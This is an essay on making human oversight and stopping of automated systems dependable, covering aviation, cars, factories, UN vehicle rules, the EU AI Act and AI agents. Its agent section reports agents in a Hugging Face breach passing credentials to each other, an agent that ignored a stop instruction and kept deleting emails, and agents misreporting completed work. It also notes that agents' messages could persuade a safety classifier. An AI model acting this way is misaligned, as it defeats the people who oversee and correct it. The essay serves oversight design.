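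The research on takeover times applies less well to AI agents. A driver has a few seconds to take over, but a program that an agent is editing can usually wait. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the user can pause or stop that agent at any time. This makes handing over much easier than it was on Flight 447. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In its sample of almost a million actions, that is still about 8,000.

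An agent's speed makes it much less practical for a person to approve each action. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. At five seconds each, a person would need about 24 hours to read 17,000 requests. Bainbridge's claim that people can't check a computer in real time seemed too strong for the Royal Majesty, but it seems about right here.

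People can approve a plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though some rejections presumably mean only that the user preferred another approach. A plan can't show what the agent will do when a step fails, and several of the incidents in Anthropic's log began with a failed step.

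The number of agents is a bigger change. In most of the laboratory experiments, each person supervised one automated system. A developer running 20 agents, each of which asks one question an hour that takes three minutes to answer, would have no time for anything else. Agents can also start other agents to do part of the work, and one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that you can't really perceive what these are doing. The closest precedent is Waymo's fleet during the power cut, but its cars got into trouble separately, though for the same reason. OpenAI's agents passed credentials and techniques to each other, so one agent's discovery could cause problems with many agents.

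With this many agents, it makes more sense to look for patterns across all of them than to watch each one. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. It mainly prevents later failures and often takes days or weeks, which would have been too slow during the Hugging Face attack.

The main difference between agents and older automation is that agents can explain themselves. An agent can report its difficulties in plain language, as Norman wanted autopilots to do, and 67% of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed check its reasoning or logs. But the explanation comes from the same model that may have misunderstood the task, and about 63% of those surveyed had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve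 something. It found that including those messages, along with the results of the agent's actions, made the classifier worse at catching overreach. People reading the same messages may be just as easy to persuade. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes, which seems sensible.

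## Which designs and rules make stopping dependable?

Operators miss failures or hesitate over them, and machines can't detect all their own limits. A dependable design must therefore keep the operator good at noticing problems, leave enough time for a takeover, and bring the process to a safe state if nobody responds.

### Doing the job by hand for ten minutes

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Volunteers did much the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiments, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. In the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the routine's failures. One group then took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions.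 After the routine resumed, that group caught significantly more of its failures.

The experiment followed participants for only about 40 more minutes of automation, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. That matters because people working by hand may miss more malfunctions than the automation does. In the similar experiments described earlier, people working alone caught about 70% of malfunctions. An automated routine caught 88%, and a supervisor caught a third of the rest, bringing the total to about 92%.

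If operators need ten minutes of manual work after every 40 minutes of automation, a fifth of the shift runs at the 70% detection rate. To keep the overall rate at 92%, the supervisor would have to catch about 79% of the malfunctions that the routine misses. If ten minutes is enough for a whole eight-hour shift, the supervisor would have to catch only 37% of them. An employer could avoid most of this drop in detection by leaving the routine running in the background during the manual period, with an alarm that sounds only if the operator misses something.

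Another option is to leave people more of the work all the time. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that, in an air traffic control simulation, people with less automation were faster to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. But in the other 2025 air traffic experiment, people who had only highlighting were the most likely to miss a failure. Less automation may help people respond faster to the failures they notice without making them more likely to notice failures.

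### Letting people see the machine fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience failures. The analysis covered 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. All the students were warned that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for one group but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the other.

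The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth. The researchers counted a miss if a student had not responded before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |

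The groups were tiny (18% is two people out of eleven), but chance would not easily explain the difference at the first silent failure. By the second, the warned students did about as well as the others, apparently because they had learned from a real failure what the other group had learned in training. The advantage of training is that the first failure an operator sees does no damage.

The training didn't protect the students from wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't check the system more often while the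 aid was silent. Training probably has to include each kind of failure that operators are supposed to catch.

The students trained and took the test in the same session, so the experiment did not test how they would have done a month later. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid when it is wrong or to miss what it doesn't report. The two findings are compatible if exposure to failures reduces these errors for a while but doesn't eliminate them.

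### When the machine checks the person

A machine can also check whether its operator is paying attention. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, a second group of volunteers got the engine task back only if they had monitored it poorly until then. This also improved detection, without giving the task back to people who were monitoring it well.

In real use, automation usually fails too rarely to show how well an operator catches failures. Airports get around this with X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener reports them. This measures screeners' attention and keeps them used to finding something. Carmakers can't test drivers the same way, because it would mean causing a steering failure in a customer's car at 130 km/h.

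Cars measure signs of attention. A camera can detect where the driver is looking and whether her eyes are closed, and a sensor in the steering wheel can detect her hands. These sensors should catch a driver who is asleep or reading a message, but they can't detect that she expects the car to brake for a bag in the road. On Volvo's test track, reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but some of those drivers still crashed.

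Unlike training, reminders don't depend on drivers' memory, so they could keep working as long as the monitoring stays on. But drivers may learn to do only the minimum needed to avoid reminders, such as glancing at the road every few seconds.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and research papers. One of its six main categories covers monitoring how well the team performs, for example by detecting that an operator is tired and adjusting the work. These requirements describe what robot designers want, but only a trial can show whether operators notice more when a robot meets them.

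### A stop in stages

If the operator may not be ready to take over, a machine that detects a limit should be able to stop in stages, rather than only carry on or give up control at once.

1. It gives early notice of a limit it can foresee, such as a motorway exit two minutes ahead.
2. It issues a takeover request, and makes the signal stronger if the operator doesn't respond.
3. It reduces its operation, for example by slowing down and starting no new manoeuvres.
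4. It enters a safe state if there is still no response.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the first two stages in their road experiment with driving assessors. Before a tunnel, an orange screen and a sound signalled that the assessor should take over without hurrying, and a red screen followed if the assessor did nothing. The assessors received 54 orange requests on the road, and only four escalated to red. The experimenters had some freedom in choosing the signals, and ordinary drivers would probably be less attentive than these experts.

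Reduced operation gives more time to respond. If a car's sensors can detect an obstacle 250 metres away, the car reaches it in about 7 seconds at 130 km/h but in about 11 seconds at 80 km/h, and at the lower speed it needs less room to stop. A gradual reduction is also less likely to cause the kind of harm that abrupt halts caused in the cases described earlier.

The last stage has to work when the earlier ones have failed. If a dirty camera causes the takeover request, the car needs another way to find the edge of the road.

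### Handing over without a jolt

When control passes between a person and a machine, the process can jump because the two are not applying the same correction. Suppose an operator has set a heating valve to 40% by hand and then switches on an automatic controller. A common type of controller calculates the valve opening, u, as

u = K × e + I

where e is how far the temperature is below its target, K sets how strongly the controller reacts to this, and I is a correction it has built up over time. If e is 5 degrees, K is 2 percentage points per degree and I is 45, the controller calculates 55%, and the valve suddenly opens by 15 points.

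To prevent this, engineers use bumpless transfer, in which the controller follows the operator's setting while it is off. At the switch to automatic, the controller sets I to 40 − 2 × 5 = 30, so its first output is also 40%, and then adjusts the valve gradually. When control returns to the operator, the manual control has to start from the automation's last output.

Steering is harder to hand back because the driver's hands may not be in position to take over. If a lane-keeping system is holding the wheel five degrees to the left against a crosswind and releases it suddenly, the car swerves. The system can instead reduce its force over a second or so as the driver takes hold. But both are steering during that time, and the driver needs to know when the system has stopped. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research in which people were confused about which mode the car was in after a handover.

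A smooth transfer can also conceal how much work the automation was doing. On Flight 006, the autopilot was holding the control wheel almost 23 degrees to the left. A pilot taking over would need the wheel to stay there at first, and would need to know its position. The automation should therefore hand over control gradually and announce the handover in a way the pilot cannot miss.

### Stop controls that bypass the automation

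A stop button that sends a request to the automation's own software works only if that software still responds to it. The AI agent that deleted a researcher's emails kept deleting them after receiving her instruction to stop. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would not have depended on the agent following instructions.

Factories have long dealt with this problem. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories.

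| Category | What happens | Example of a suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once. | A small conveyor that stops quickly by itself |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then loses power. | A robot arm that might drop its load |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power. | A normal pause between jobs |

An emergency stop must cut power to the machine (category 0 or 1), because a fault could set a powered machine moving again. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; someone has to start it separately. Similarly, in an example from Mavridou and colleagues, a person authorises a robot's restart after a failure. The Cruise robotaxi had no such restriction when it moved off with a woman underneath it.

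Where the process can't stop, as in flight, the independent control should switch to a simpler fallback instead of cutting the power.

An emergency stop also has to be easy enough to use that people don't wait until they are certain. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops unless the leader has cleared the problem.

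Pulling the cord over a doubtful problem takes a minute of someone's time instead of idling the factory. By the earlier formula for when waiting is worthwhile, a worker should therefore act on a much smaller suspicion. The cord still depends on managers who don't punish people for pulling it, because a worker who expects trouble for stopping the line doesn't really have the authority to stop it.

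### When the car must notice

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in the countries that adopt them, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. Two of these regulations divide the work of detecting and stopping between the driver and the vehicle in almost opposite ways.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road. They may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where opposing traffic is physically separated. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the original limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised it to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop. The condition makes sense because a car that stops in its lane is much safer in a traffic jam than on a fast motorway.

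The regulation requires the manufacturer to declare the conditions its system can handle. The car must detect when it is leaving those conditions and then issue a takeover request. The regulation doesn't itself ban driving at night, in rain or through roadworks.

| Time after the takeover request | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Alert the driver and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the alert stronger |
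| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't responded |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre brings the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

These timings determine how far ahead the car has to know about a limit. If it travels at speed v, waits T seconds for the driver and then brakes at a rate a, it covers

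D = vT + v² / (2a)

If a driver needs 10 seconds to take over and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it takes about 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 525 metres from 130 km/h. A map can give the car that much notice of a motorway exit, but a camera will rarely detect a fallen ladder that far ahead, so the car has to deal with sudden obstacles itself while it waits for the driver.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the car is meant to drive safely throughout.

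For approval, the rule requires a good deal of evidence about the car, including tests of whether it issues takeover requests and stops when nobody responds. The rule also requires that drivers get "sufficient time" for a safe takeover, but it doesn't specify what proportion of ordinary drivers must manage one. Ten seconds is consistent with one of the reviews mentioned earlier, though drivers' attention to the road may take 15 seconds or more to recover. The automatic stop protects a driver who does nothing, but not one who grabs the wheel after three seconds and steers the wrong way.

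### When the driver must notice

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver constantly supervises. Amendments have since let some systems start manoeuvres on motorways by themselves. The car must warn the driver of limits and failures it detects, but the driver is responsible for detecting the rest.

The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. If she keeps looking away, the car must warn her to look back, generally within five seconds. If she ignores increasingly strong warnings, the car must bring itself to a stop.

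At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds. In the earlier example, a car that stopped turning on a motorway bend began to leave its lane after about 1.9 seconds, which could be before the first reminder was due. Driver monitoring can keep people from ignoring the road for minutes at a time, but it can't ensure that they catch a failure that leaves them two seconds to react.

The regulation usefully requires manufacturers to show that drivers can control the system and to monitor its safety once it is in use. But it relies on drivers to catch silent failures without setting a minimum share that they must catch. Regulation 157 has less need for such a minimum because it requires the car to detect its own limits and to stop if the driver doesn't respond.

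UN regulators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that isn't limited to lane keeping. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A safety case could include trials of how people take over from the system, which would be more informative than a fixed number of seconds for doing so.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

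Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must build suitable oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. The article largely doesn't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

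Article 14's mention of a safe state is welcome, because halting a program partway through a task can leave problems behind. But the article doesn't require the stop control to be independent of the system it stops, as a factory's emergency stop should be.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had only a warning missed the aid's first silent failure. A separate article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Organisations could let these people practise on planted failures.

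The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Testing the person as well as the machine

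Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, but it sets no detection rate or response time. A provider could supply a clear display, a manual and a stop button without showing that anyone would press the button in time.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such arrangements. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The template records who monitors the system, what information they receive, when they should intervene and what authority they have. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

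A completed template can show that nobody is assigned to read an alert, which would have been useful at Knight Capital, but it can't show whether the person assigned would notice the alert. Gaube and colleagues treat testing whether oversight meets legal requirements as an open problem, because the criteria are hard to measure and standard tests may not capture how people, technology and organisations interact. For systems of many interacting agents, they suggest that real-time oversight may not be feasible and that designers may have to restrict what the agents can do beforehand.

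Their account of what oversight needs still suggests how a test might work. The right information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene effectively. An organisation could plant harmless failures at unpredictable times during normal work and record how far the overseer gets through these steps. The remedy would depend on whether the overseer never opened the alert, for example, or read it but lacked permission to stop the system.

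Such a test has to be fairly large. Catching 29 planted failures in a row is reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that an overseer catches at least 90% of failures of that kind. But an overseer who really catches 95% would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time, so a fair test needs more failures and has to allow some misses. It also has to use people who have worked with the system for weeks, since volunteers on their first day may still expect it to fail.

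The time limit for stopping an automated process should depend on how long its errors can still be prevented or reversed. If an unauthorised payment can be reversed for an hour, an overseer who stops it within 20 minutes has acted in time. A driver who needs three seconds to respond is too slow for a car that leaves its lane in two, so the manufacturer would have to make the machine responsible for that stop or keep the system off roads where this can happen.
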